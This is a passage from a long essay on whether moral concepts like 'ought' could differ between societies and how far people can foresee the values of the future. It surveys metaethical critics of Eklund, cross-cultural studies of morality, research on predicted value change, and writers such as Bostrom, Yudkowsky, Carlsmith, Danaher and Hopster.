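A concept's normative role might also determine what it refers to for an irrelevant reason. Eklund imagines a capricious god who decides that all concepts with the role of "right" apply to the same acts. The Others could then no longer mean something different by "right", but the god's decision would not make those acts worth choosing. Similarly, a terrible performance of a song is the best one if it is the only one.

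### The critics

In his review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson admires the book but complains that Eklund says little about what a normative role is. The gap is serious because the scenario depends on two societies' words having the same role. If the role of "ought" includes a readiness to feel guilty, a society that relied entirely on public shame might already have a different "ought" from ours. If the role is only to settle what to do, almost everyone who deliberates has a concept with that role.

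McPherson also thinks that Eklund dismisses too quickly the idea that our concepts, unlike the Others', refer to genuinely normative properties. Eklund rejects this idea in a single paragraph, arguing that the Others can say that their concepts refer to normative* properties. In a later paper, McPherson argued that ruling out the Others would do nothing to show that ardent realism is possible. Eklund replied that he had claimed only that ruling them out was necessary, not sufficient. If doing so doesn't help, he thinks that counts against ardent realism.

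Lau argues that Eklund's problem contains two questions, one about whether some concepts are normatively privileged and another about which concepts to adopt. An ardent realist might answer the first by saying what privilege is, as chemists did for water by identifying it with H2O. But chemists had samples of water to test, whereas nobody has a sample of normative privilege or an agreed way to recognize one without using the concepts in dispute.

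Lau thinks the second question would remain open even if somebody answered the first. Facts can settle what to do for a person who already has an aim. For example, someone who craves ice cream knows what to do on learning that there is some in the fridge. Likewise, someone who aims to use privileged concepts could decide which concept to use by learning which one is privileged, but few people have that aim. An ardent realist could reply that all action shares a built-in aim. Lau lists six rival accounts of that aim, including self-understanding and overcoming challenges, and doubts that any of them has much to do with privileged concepts.

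Lau sees no single fatal objection to ardent realism but suspects that it may die "a death by a thousand cuts". He still thinks we can reasonably believe that our concepts are privileged and stop trying to prove it from neutral premises. Every argument has to start from some premise, and nobody can argue a person who rejects all the rules of logic into accepting them. This attitude towards "ought" seems reasonable, but an equally reflective member of the Others could take the same attitude towards "ought*".

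### Deciding without a fact

Justin Clarke-Doane compares ethics with geometry. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line, while in other consistent geometries there are none or many. If each geometry is true of its own kind of space, there is no further mathematical question about which one is really true. Clarke-Doane supposes that every consistent ethical theory is likewise true of its own properties, so that besides goodness there is "shgoodness" and so on. Even then, the doctor would have to decide whether to give the blood. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, concludes that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

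Eklund replies that this depends on what "settling what to do" means. If it means actually deciding, the conclusion is familiar, since people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. If it means anything less, there could also be a question of "what to do*", and the symmetry returns. Clarke-Doane stresses that an agent must reach a single answer because she can only do one thing. That is true, but it doesn't imply that two doctors in the same position must reach the same answer.

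Expressivists, who are non-cognitivists like Stevenson, may seem to avoid the problem more easily. If "ought" and "ought*" both express approval, a speaker who approves of respecting the refusal will say that the doctor both ought and ought* to respect it. For that speaker, the two words never conflict. Eklund answers that this shows only that the speaker uses both words to express her approval, not that what she approves of has any more backing than what the Others approve of.

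Shamik Dasgupta argues that artificial intelligence forces people to make a choice of this kind. They can keep their inherited ethical concepts or adopt new ones, and he thinks no fact settles which they should do. The concept of killing illustrates how such a choice might arise. People developed it for beings with one body each, whom nobody could copy. If someone copies an AI system and deletes the original, people could stretch the old concept to cover the case, decide that it doesn't apply, or invent a new concept for such deletions.

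Choosing between concepts of killing is easier, however, than choosing between "ought" and "ought*". People can ask which concept of killing they ought to use and consider how each would affect everyone involved. The difficulty Eklund describes arises only when "ought" itself is in question, so the claim that no fact settles the choice is much more plausible if AI leads people to question their thinnest concepts, such as "ought", as well as concepts such as killing.

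### Denying that there is another "ought"

Someone who thinks ought* is impossible can argue from a simpler word, "and". Suppose another society joins sentences with the word "#". Its members infer both A and B from "A # B", and they infer "A # B" from A and B together. If these inferences never lead from truth to falsehood, then "A # B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. So "#" means "and", and no society could have a rival "and*" that had the same role but was true in different cases. On this view, any word that people use to settle what to do likewise means "ought", however bizarre their opinions about what they ought to do.

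The comparison is incomplete. Requiring the rules for "#" to preserve truth determines when "A # B" is true, because those rules connect sentences with other sentences. The rule for "ought" connects a judgement with an action, and actions are neither true nor false. A defender could say that "ought" refers to whatever makes the resulting actions correct, but the Others can say that their word refers to whatever makes the resulting actions correct*.

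Camil Golub, whose argument Eklund discusses in his 2026 paper, offers a different defence. If the Others' concept doesn't compete with ours, we can ignore it, as we would the rules of a game we don't play. If it does compete, then who is right about the transfusion is an ordinary moral question, which we can argue about by asking, for example, whose body it is. If we succeed, we will have shown that our claims are true and theirs are false. Eklund asks what would *make* ours true and theirs false. He thinks other realists could give any such answer too, and it would face the same difficulties.

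Eklund's objection is fair if the aim is to show that reality favors our morality. But Golub is right about how people behave when they meet a rival morality. Abolitionists, for example, didn't ask whether slave-owners meant the same thing by "wrong". They argued about what slavery did to the enslaved, and some of their opponents changed their minds, which is some evidence that the two sides shared a concept, though not that every society must share it.

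If ought* is impossible, all societies have been talking about the same thing when they said "ought". Many must then have been badly wrong about it, and ours could easily be one of them. Dogramaci avoids this conclusion by doubting that distant societies disagree. But most people already believe that whole societies have been wrong about slavery, so they may find the conclusion acceptable.

A visitor from the year 3500 could explain her "ought" to a present-day listener whether or not it was the same as his. He would understand that her people use it to settle what to do, and with enough examples he could learn what they apply it to. But even if he understood a different "ought", he and the visitor might still have no shared standard for judging who is right. If their "oughts" are the same and they disagree about a transfusion, at least one of them is mistaken, and further argument might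 show which. If their "oughts" differ, he could know everything she knows and still have to decide which "ought" to act on.

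## 2013 to 2026: what studies show about moral difference and moral prediction

Anthropologists and psychologists study what real people praise and condemn, whereas Eklund could give his invented society whatever moral words his argument needed. By comparing societies, they have found a good deal of agreement and some surprising differences. Psychologists have also studied how people expect their own and others' values to change.

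### Seven kinds of cooperation

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse looked for a moral core that all societies share. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two men who want the same field can avoid a fight by splitting it, or by leaving it to whoever had it first. From game theory and biology they derived seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They predicted that people everywhere would consider all seven good.

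They tested this on 60 societies, including the Azande, from a large archive of ethnographies. In each society, at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had stayed for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and marked any praise or blame for the seven behaviours. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, went through the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed.

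Of the study's 962 moral verdicts, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid. Seven other paragraphs described people in Chuuk approving of respect for property.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a program to count words. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

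| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group loyalty | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (for the program, also generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Deference | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The program finds too much. In the paragraphs that people had already coded, 138 were about family values. The program picked out 110 of these, along with 469 others. Alfano and colleagues reply that it overcounts by about as much everywhere, so the true figures for the other 196 societies are probably close to those for the first 60. That is reasonable, but a count of words can't distinguish praise from blame. A paragraph saying that a people does not admire brave men still contains the word "brave". (Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality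 as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, have since built a new dictionary from the judgements of many human readers.)

When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. A Navajo man thanked an ethnographer by saying, "Thanks, you can do it again some day." Some Pashtun adults encourage children to steal because they think a successful theft shows self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between shared values, such as courage and respect for property. This explains the Pashtun thefts better than the !Kung attitude to fighting, because the !Kung seem not to care about one of the seven values.

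### One practice, coded twice

Fairness turned up in only 15 per cent of the 60 societies, mostly because of how the authors defined it. Many peoples praise sharing, but the two authors counted it as fairness only if it settled or prevented a dispute, while the third coder counted sharing in general. Before the three discussed it, the authors had marked 59 paragraphs as evidence of fairness and the third coder had marked 170, and they agreed on only 22. The final count used the strict definition, which left 17 paragraphs from nine societies. With the broad definition, fairness would have looked far more common.

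The heading for property was much broader, and property turned up in 90 per cent of societies. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied a good deal in who could own what, including whether people could own each other, and that narrower categories would have been rarer. If a man's neighbours praise him for returning a runaway slave to her owner, their society and one that has abolished slavery both value "respecting others' property", but they hold opposite views on "treating a person as property".

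The physician of 1200 and his visitor would also look alike under this coding. The instructions list fulfilling a contract under reciprocity and respecting personal space under property. A coder could therefore find both values in medieval Salerno and in a modern hospital, and the results wouldn't show that only the modern patients could refuse treatment.

The coders also relied on the ethnographers' English wording. They were told to count the mere mention of "property rights" as approval. The Kapauku of New Guinea call their idea of justice *uta-uta*, or "half-half", and their ethnographer wrote that this comes very close to equity. He may be right, but an interpreter who follows the principle of charity will tend to find familiar values, and a coder who reads only the translation can't correct for that.

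In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could falsify the theory. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban suggested the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said people had obeyed even when starving. Curry and colleagues replied that people might protect the cow as a mother, as a symbol of their group, out of gratitude for what it provides or as a sign of wealth. If this rule can fit under four of the theory's seven headings, it is hard to think of one that would fit under none and so falsify the theory.

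Still, the coders could have found a society that thought it wicked to help a brother or return a favour, and they found none. That is good evidence that there are limits to how much moralities can differ, but we can learn little from it about morality at the level of detail where the visitor to Salerno had trouble.

Researchers can also derive moral categories from what people wrote. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* applies this method to lists of acts that traditional societies expected the gods to punish. This should help catch concerns that modern theories leave out, although somebody still has to decide how similar two taboos must be to count as one category.

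### Accidents and intentions

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, in Los Angeles, and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, a man hits someone, takes someone's bag, poisons a well or eats forbidden food, deliberately in some versions and by accident in others. Listeners judged how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what others would think of him.

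Across all ten societies, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was intentional. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for the food taboo. The overall effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it was not significant among the Himba of southern Africa or the people of Yasawa in Fiji.

All the societies were much more lenient towards a man who struck someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. None of them excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy. This is weak evidence against Fricker's view that we should not blame people for living by the morals of their day, because the man in the story held a view that his own community rejected.

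The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) criticized the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. Yasawans gave almost the same mild ratings to everything, including the poisoning, and he suspected they thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, whereas people on Yasawa nearly all know one another. He doubted that words such as "bad" and "punishment" matched closely enough across the ten languages to make the ratings comparable. Barrett conceded that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories, though he thought the data were still worth having. The differences may therefore not be moral ones.

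Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, later argued that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. This led Barrett to reject the idea that some cultures simply care less about intentions. American law, for example, can penalise a driver for speeding whether or not she meant to. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Yet the same people treat killing a neighbour's chicken by accident differently from killing it on purpose. An outsider who asked only about incest might have concluded that they had no concept of an innocent mistake.

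*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accept it. Williams would probably have welcomed this finding, although people who condemn distant wrongs more mildly are still doing something that his relativism of distance implied was pointless.

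### Is it immoral to spit?

Chinese dictionaries translate "immoral" as *bu daode*. Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, in *Immorality East and West*, checked this with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong, and all but one gave or chose that translation. The researchers then asked students in China, Canada and Australia to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. They did mention spitting in the street, which hardly any Western students mentioned.

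In the next study, other students sorted 26 acts into "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11 per cent of Westerners. Only 42 per cent in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81 per cent of Westerners. The other 58 per cent in Beijing called it wrong but said "immoral" wasn't the best word. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students regard killing as a matter for the criminal law, whereas *daode* concerns the good character people show in small daily acts, an idea with a long Confucian history.

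In the last study, Buchtel and colleagues tested how closely the use of the two words matched harm and incivility. They had participants rate each act for both, then compared the ratings with the share of people who called the act immoral. Among Americans, that share correlated more strongly with harmfulness (0.92) than with incivility (0.75). Incivility was the much stronger correlate among Chinese participants (0.83, against 0.27 for harmfulness). But the two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80.

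So a standard translation can be badly misleading even when both sides agree about the acts. An American who read that most students in Beijing did not call murder immoral would be appalled, but would have misunderstood them. The case resembles Davidson's example of the ketch and the yawl, except that here the researchers could settle the matter by offering a third answer.

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that English speakers make this kind of mistake all the time. In her theory, every language has exact equivalents for a few dozen simple meanings, including "good" and "bad". But in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she argues that "right", "wrong" and "fair" are peculiar to English and grew out of its history. German speakers, for instance, borrowed the word *fair*. If she is right, a researcher who asks whether all peoples have a sense of right and wrong is relying on concepts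 specific to English.

John Mikhail, who compares moral knowledge to grammar, sees more in common between languages. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he wrote that every natural language seems to have words or phrases for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden. He and Wierzbicka could both be right, because "forbidden" doesn't mean the same as "wrong". The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but nobody thinks the move is morally wrong. And people who have no single word for "wrong" can still say that something is bad to do and that people must not do it. That is close enough to "wrong" for most purposes, so a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept.

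### Expecting to stay the same

Research suggests that people are poor at imagining even small changes in their values. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported, in their personalities, their tastes and how much they cared about values such as success and security. For example, 25-year-olds expected to change less by 35 than 35-year-olds said they had changed since 25.

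The comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked this for personality, but not for values, using an American survey that had measured the same people about ten years apart. They found that the error was mainly in the predictions.

There is also a statistical difficulty. The researchers measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 3, and thinks that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4. If she has to give one number, 3 is a sensible answer, so her predicted change is 0. But the change she should expect, ignoring direction, is

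(1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67

After ten years she will know which way she moved and can report it. People like her would appear to have the illusion even though their expectations were correct. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, but a study that asked people for a range instead of a single number would be more convincing.

### Expecting others to come round

Across six studies in *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (2017), Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton found that people tended to expect others' opinions to move towards their own on politics, science and entertainment. The tendency appeared in several cultures and was strongest when people thought of their views as objective. It was also larger than the tendency to overestimate how many people already agree with us.

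If supporters and opponents of a president both expect the public to join them, at least one side is wrong, but both may be reasonable. Someone who thinks the evidence favours her view, and that people gradually learn from evidence, should expect others to come to agree with her. Sometimes they do. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 69 per cent in 2024. Supporters who expected in 1996 to win the argument were right, though their opponents probably expected to win it too.

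Someone who makes both mistakes will expect her own values to stay the same and everyone else's to move towards them, so she will imagine a future that largely shares her values. Neither study covered a period of centuries or norms that nobody had yet thought of. But if people have trouble predicting values ten years ahead on familiar questions, there is no reason to expect them to do better 1,500 years ahead on unfamiliar ones.

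### From sixty societies to the year 3500

Finding no counterexample in a sample does limit how common counterexamples can be. If a share *p* of all societies condemned some behaviour, the chance of picking *n* societies at random and missing every one of them would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 5 per cent for respect for property, which Curry and colleagues found in 54 societies, but only when *p* is about 28 per cent for fairness, which they found in nine. The evidence on fairness therefore can't rule out that a quarter of societies condemn it, though that seems unlikely. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats the societies as independent random picks with equally good records. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

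The calculation doesn't apply to the year 3500, since nobody could have picked a society that doesn't exist yet. The ethnographies that Curry and colleagues used appeared between 1704 and 2009 and describe people who had relatives, grew old and competed for scarce things. The theory gives a reason to think the pattern will last, because people who still face these problems will presumably still praise those who help to solve them. But this reasoning doesn't cover people who don't face them, such as members of a society that no longer raises children in families.

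Even if all seven values survive, morality could still change a great deal. Curry and colleagues couldn't measure how societies ranked the values, though they had the impression that family came before group in some places and after it in others. Someone who knew only that people in the year 3500 valued loyalty, fairness and property would not know whom those people blamed or what they blamed them for.

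Some moral differences between today's societies may also be fairly recent. Barrett and colleagues conjecture that the great weight Westerners give to intentions developed within the last few millennia, perhaps because strangers had to settle disputes in front of a judge. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups with more trade and money told more stories featuring trust and moral values that apply to everyone. He also found tentative evidence that trade was part of the cause. If moral outlooks depend this much on courts and markets, predicting the morals of the year 3500 would first require predicting its institutions.

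## 2003 to 2026: attempts to picture the morals of the future

Novelists can invent the institutions of the future instead of predicting them, and Olaf Stapledon invented about two billion years of them in *Last and First Men* (1930). His narrator is one of the last human beings, who live on Neptune, and he sends the book by telepathy to a writer of Einstein's time. He calls this writer's brain "docile but scarcely adequate", and warns that much of what he would like to tell his readers "lies wholly beyond the range of your imagination". He also complains that people who write about the future fill it with beings like themselves. That complaint seems fair, given psychologists' findings that people expect their own values to change little.

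Stapledon wrote that the Last Men had thoughts he couldn't have, so he couldn't describe any of them. Later writers have tried to say more by arguing about what future people might value, inventing societies that shock their own authors, and mapping the ways values can change.

### Values beyond human reach

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Transhumanist Values* (2003) that people may already have values they are unable to imagine. Transhumanists hope to extend human life and abilities with technology, perhaps until people become "posthuman". Bostrom points out that chimpanzees can't understand what it is like to be human, with human ambitions and philosophies, and he thinks people may be equally unable to understand a posthuman life. He then uses a theory of value from the American philosopher David Lewis:

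1. Something is a value for a person if she would want to want it, once she was fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.
2. People alive today might want to want some posthuman activities on those terms, although they lack the faculties to become acquainted with them.
3. So some posthuman activities may be values for people alive today.

The conclusion is modest, and it has a parallel in ordinary life. A six-year-old who finds kissing disgusting will probably want love when she is older, so her disgust is poor evidence that love has no place in a good life for her.

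But the child only has to grow up, whereas Bostrom's argument may require a new kind of brain, which could itself produce the desire. Suppose an operation lets people sense magnetic fields and also makes them love doing so. The patients would all say they were glad to want it, but they would say the same if the operation had made them love counting bathroom tiles. Lewis's phrase "want to want" excludes many addicts, who wish they didn't crave their drug, but it doesn't exclude an operation that changes both what people want and what they want to want. L. A. Paul's vampire example raises the same doubt. Bostrom would have to distinguish changes that inform a person from changes that replace her preferences, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for faculties nobody can describe.

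What a person would want can also differ from what is good. A slave-owner who knew everything about slavery might still want to want slaves. By Lewis's definition, owning them would then be a value for him, but it wouldn't follow that owning anyone is permissible. The argument is about what may be good for a person, while morality is largely about what people owe one another.

In a later paper, Bostrom wrote that his case for posthuman life is consistent with many theories of value, so he may not need Lewis's. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, argues that the case still needs some assurance that the process of valuing is universal, so that present morals connect with posthuman ones. Rubin (2009) doubts this connection even for aims that sound familiar. Transhumanists promise health, wealth and longer life, but Rubin thinks rebuilding humanity would change what those aims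 mean, in ways people may be unable to grasp now. For example, "health" might mean something different to a person who could replace her body.

### Benjamin Franklin in the present

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, asked what would happen if someone brought Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would agree that life had improved, but that much of it would still amaze, disgust and frighten him. Yudkowsky expects a good future to do the same to people alive today because it would be better, not because it would have a hidden flaw.

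He also warns against reasoning backwards from the shock. Most possible changes make things worse, and only a few of the things that would disturb us are improvements. Suppose that 1 in 20 possible changes to a society would improve it, and that half the improvements and half the other changes would shock us. Then 1 in 20 of the shocking changes is an improvement, which is what we would have guessed without the shock. If three-quarters of the other changes would shock us, the share of improvements among the shocking ones is

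0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.75) ≈ 0.034

or about 1 in 30. Shock would then count against a change, though not decisively.

Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. For example, he got rid of textbooks and made it rude to discuss science in public, for the same reason that it is rude to give away the end of a film. To his surprise, he was soon half-persuaded that textbooks do take the fun out of science. He couldn't do the same with a second world.

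The exercise is a good way to break the habit of imagining a future that agrees with oneself, but it is more limited than it seems. Yudkowsky only added ideas in which he already saw some merit, and he could explain the ban on textbooks in a sentence. He would never have included a norm that seemed pointless to him. His change of mind is also only weak evidence that the ideas were good. Although he had set out to offend himself, he later suspected that an imagined world becomes a trap when it suits one person too well.

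### A wrong that later people have forgotten

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) deals with a change that is much harder to accept. In one chapter, a man born five hundred years earlier tells a spaceship's commander that his generation was horrified when its descendants legalised rape, but he can't explain why. He says there are no words for it, and that his generation had a memory of disaster. The commander lacks a concept that people used to have, unlike the physician of 1200, who lacked one that people acquired later.

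Yudkowsky ended the chapter with a note saying that he supports present law on consent and thinks it draws the line in the correct place. In the comments he explained that the boundaries of consent in the story were meant to have moved, not disappeared. The future people would still have a point at which refusal was binding, but no concept directly analogous to ours. One reader objected that he had used the word "rape" without considering what rape is, a means of torturing and dominating women, and had treated its legalisation as a sign of how well adjusted a future society was. Others tried to repair the story by supposing that people's minds or bodies had changed so much that the act no longer hurt anybody.

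The objection seems right. If the harm has really gone, the story needs to show how, because readers have no reason to believe it if they are told only that the commander finds the old law quaint.

Some moral concepts disappear without loss. Jeroen Hopster's *Future value change* (2022) gives the example of bastardy, which was a grave moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and now has almost no moral significance there. Nobody needs the concept back, since it mostly hurt children who had done nothing wrong. This suggests asking whom a lost norm protected and what protects those people now. Laws on consent protect people from what others would do to their bodies, so a visitor to the commander's society should find out what happens to someone who refuses.

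She couldn't settle the matter by asking whether anyone complained. Carmita Wood had no name for what the professor at Cornell was doing to her, but she took the stairs to avoid him. Fear, injuries and avoidance are evidence of harm even when people have no word for it. The commander relies on worse evidence when he asks how much the old man lost in the prediction markets by betting on the disaster he expected, as though a lost bet would prove that no disaster came. Markets pay out only on recorded harms, and a society that had lost the concept of a harm might not record it.

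### Two ways of trusting later minds

The old man decides that people his age should advise the young and let them decide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deferring to people who know more than we do. He imagines millions of digital minds, descended from human ones and each filling a fifty-storey building, that spend a thousand years trying to understand everything from economics to art.

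Carlsmith uses the term "concrete deference" for assuming that these minds would answer the questions we ask now. They would know what a minimum wage does to employment, which drugs cure which cancers, and perhaps the true theory of well-being. In "sublime deference", we assume that they would think about things we can't conceive of and would have dropped many of our questions. A person in 1500 might have expected people today to have perfected exorcism, and Aristotle might have expected a finished theory of the "vegetative soul", which he thought plants had. People today can describe roughly what those questions were about, but they don't answer them. They still talk about rocks, though they know far more about them than Aristotle did.

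Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways. He expects many of our ordinary concepts to survive, but suspects that questions about consciousness or the ethics of population size will turn out like questions about exorcism, because philosophers are so confused about them. The physician of Salerno would have needed both kinds of deference too. His visitor could have told him whether the truth hastens a dying patient's death, but she would have told him to stop asking how best to keep a patient from learning it.

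Sublime deference is hard to act on, because people can't follow advice they can't state. Carlsmith also makes deference easy by imagining minds that have spent a thousand years in honest inquiry, but the people of 3500 may have spent that time differently. Someone who deferred to them merely because they came later would have to accept whatever the commander said about consent.

### Mapping possible values

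In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher of the University of Galway proposes a more systematic study. He defines an axiology as a list of goods and bads, a view of who counts morally, a ranking of these values and beings, and an attitude towards what is valuable, such as maximising or protecting it. He calls the set of all such combinations "axiological possibility space" and wants researchers to work out how societies might move through it.

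A society's morals can change when it widens or narrows the circle of those who count, adds or drops a value, or changes the ranking. Danaher interprets the end of slavery as either a wider circle or a more equal ranking, and the loss of the idea that sex before marriage is bad as a change in which values a society holds. He thinks new ideas and new material conditions, especially technology, jointly drive these changes.

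He suggests starting with small maps. For example, some theories of political freedom object only to actual interference in people's lives, while others also object when someone merely could interfere. Some theories object to all interference, and others only to interference that is unjustified. Combining the two choices gives four conceptions of freedom. The maps soon become unmanageable, though. Ranking just the seven kinds of cooperation studied by Curry and colleagues, with no ties, can be done in

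7! = 5,040

ways. Danaher recommends computers for the larger maps, history and psychology for finding out what causes values to change, and organised group work to stop each author from pursuing a pet theory.

Danaher's own sketch adapts the historian Ian Morris's theory that a society's values follow from how it captures energy. According to Morris, farming societies depended on heavy manual labour and on handing land down through families, so they came to justify inequality and to prize women's sexual purity. Danaher replaces energy with intelligence. A society that relied on the intelligence of individuals would value self-reliance and freedom, and one that relied on the intelligence of groups would value cohesion and the common good. If machines did the important thinking, people might come to value leisure, play and abundance. He places real societies inside a triangle formed by these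 three extremes, and admits the model is too simple.

Danaher expects critics to say that people can't imagine moralities unlike their own. He answers that an inquirer only needs to describe another morality, not find it compelling, and that historians and anthropologists do this all the time, as "tourists" in other outlooks. This answers the problem of imaginative resistance well, but it is weaker against the problem of missing concepts. A historian can learn the concepts of phlogiston chemistry because Priestley left an account of them, but we have no such account of the morals of the future.

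A scholar in Salerno who tried Danaher's method in 1200 could have drawn a respectable map, listing the soul, health, honour and family. He might have imagined societies that put the body first or counted serfs as the equals of lords. He would probably not have imagined a society in which a sick man's refusal overrides his doctor's knowledge, because he had no category for it. Danaher says he aims to plan for different scenarios, not to predict. His maps cover a wide range of possibilities, but nearly all of them are made from values people already recognise.

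### Limiting the map to realistic changes

Danaher's example of a silly possibility is a world whose only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He excludes it as implausible, and Hopster asks what makes a possibility plausible. Hopster requires positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism that would bring the change about or a precedent in history. It isn't enough that nothing we know rules the possibility out, since nothing strictly rules out the knee-scratching world.

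Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too heavily on the goods that philosophers already list. Few people had clearly stated the value of sustainability before the late twentieth century, and it doesn't reduce to pleasure, knowledge, beauty or anything else on Danaher's list. Privacy used to be about physical space and is now largely about information. Hopster therefore advises looking at the problems societies are about to face, because people often develop new norms in response.

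His two demands conflict. History suggests that new values can be almost anything, but requiring positive support rules out the ones nobody has thought of. In 1200, a very perceptive church lawyer could have supported patients' rights by pointing to the rights of bishops and petitioners, but it would have been an odd thing to look for.

Hopster's other proposal comes from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered it highly unlikely that the Atlantic currents behind the Gulf Stream would collapse this century. Hopster thinks planners should consider the possibility anyway, because the damage would be so great. He likewise advises engineers to look for realistic changes in values that would make a design harmful, rather than guess which change is most likely, and to keep the design adjustable.

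This is sensible advice for an engineer, but whoever issues the resulting warnings has to decide what counts as harm by today's values. For example, a list of risks drawn up in Salerno could easily have included patients who refuse treatment.

### What the ventilator did to death

Machines have already changed one of the oldest human concepts, death. For most of history, people counted someone as dead when the heart and breathing had stopped. HCPLive's *How Jahi McMath's Case Exposed the Limits of Brain Death* (2026) mentions that attendants once checked whether a pope was dead by tapping his head with a small hammer. Then hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working by supplying the blood with oxygen. Halsband (2025), in *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, points out that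 these patients were dead by one test and alive by another, so doctors and relatives no longer knew how they ought to treat them.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* attributes the proposal partly to rising costs, worry about treatment that helped nobody, and the new field of heart transplantation. A surgeon who took a beating heart from a hopelessly unconscious patient risked breaking the law against homicide. American law now defines death as the permanent end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function. The New Atlantis' *What and When Is Death?* calls patients who meet only the brain standard "heart-beating cadavers".

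People have never fully agreed on the new concept of brain death. Jahi McMath, a Californian girl whom doctors declared brain-dead in 2013, spent almost five years on a ventilator because her family did not accept that she had died. BioEdge's *Are 'brain dead' patients really dead?* (2025) reports that the bioethicists Michael Nair-Collins and Frank Miller still argue that such patients keep the integrated functioning of a living body. Philosophers call the deliberate redesign of a concept "conceptual engineering". Sarkar (2025), in *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, mentions that the distinction between nature and technology may also need redesigning, because engineering the climate would blur it.

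Hopster's method would have worked fairly well here. Anyone in 1900 who imagined a breathing machine could have asked whether a patient with a beating heart and a ruined brain was alive. Predicting the answer would have been much harder, because it depended on transplant surgery, hospital budgets and the law of homicide. Explaining the problem to someone from an earlier century looks easier than foreseeing it. The physician of 1200 would probably have asked where the soul was, but he knew what bellows were and could have followed the puzzle once his visitor described the machine.

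### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Other writers ask what later generations will condemn in ours. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our society is probably committing grave wrongs without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Unlike Bernard Williams's relativism of distance, his argument assumes that there are moral facts that a society can get wrong.

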